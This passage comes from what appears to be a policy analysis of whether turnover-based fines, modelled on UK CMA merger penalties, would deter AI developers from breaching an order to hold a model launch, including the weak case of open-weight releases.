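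If the daily penalty ran for the full eight weeks, the maximum penalties would total about $3.9 billion. Breaking the order would then pay only if the model raised revenue by more than about 38%. This comparison is rough, because revenue is not profit and customers who arrive early may stay for years. But it suggests that the caps are high enough to deter a breach for most launches, provided the regulator is willing to set penalties much closer to them than the CMA has.

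The choice of which year's turnover to base a fine on matters more than the percentage. In October 2021, the CMA based Facebook's maximum fine on its 2019 turnover, which made little difference for a company of Facebook's age. If a regulator based Anthropic's penalties on its rate of revenue a year earlier, the eight-week maximum would fall from $3.9 billion to about $320 million, less than a third of the gain from launching early. A law for AI developers should therefore base fines on the latest quarter's revenue.

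If the hold covers only the UK, the penalties look much stronger. A developer that makes less than 5% of its sales in the UK would owe more each day under the maximum daily penalty than it earned there. But that also makes withdrawing from the UK cheaper than disobeying.

Penalties based on turnover are least effective against an open-weight release. A developer that gives its model away may have little revenue, and an individual who leaks the weights would face a fixed penalty of at most £30,000 under the merger rules. A daily penalty gives a company a reason to end a breach, but a developer can publish weights in moments, and taking them down would not end the breach. The regulator would do better to get an injunction before publication.
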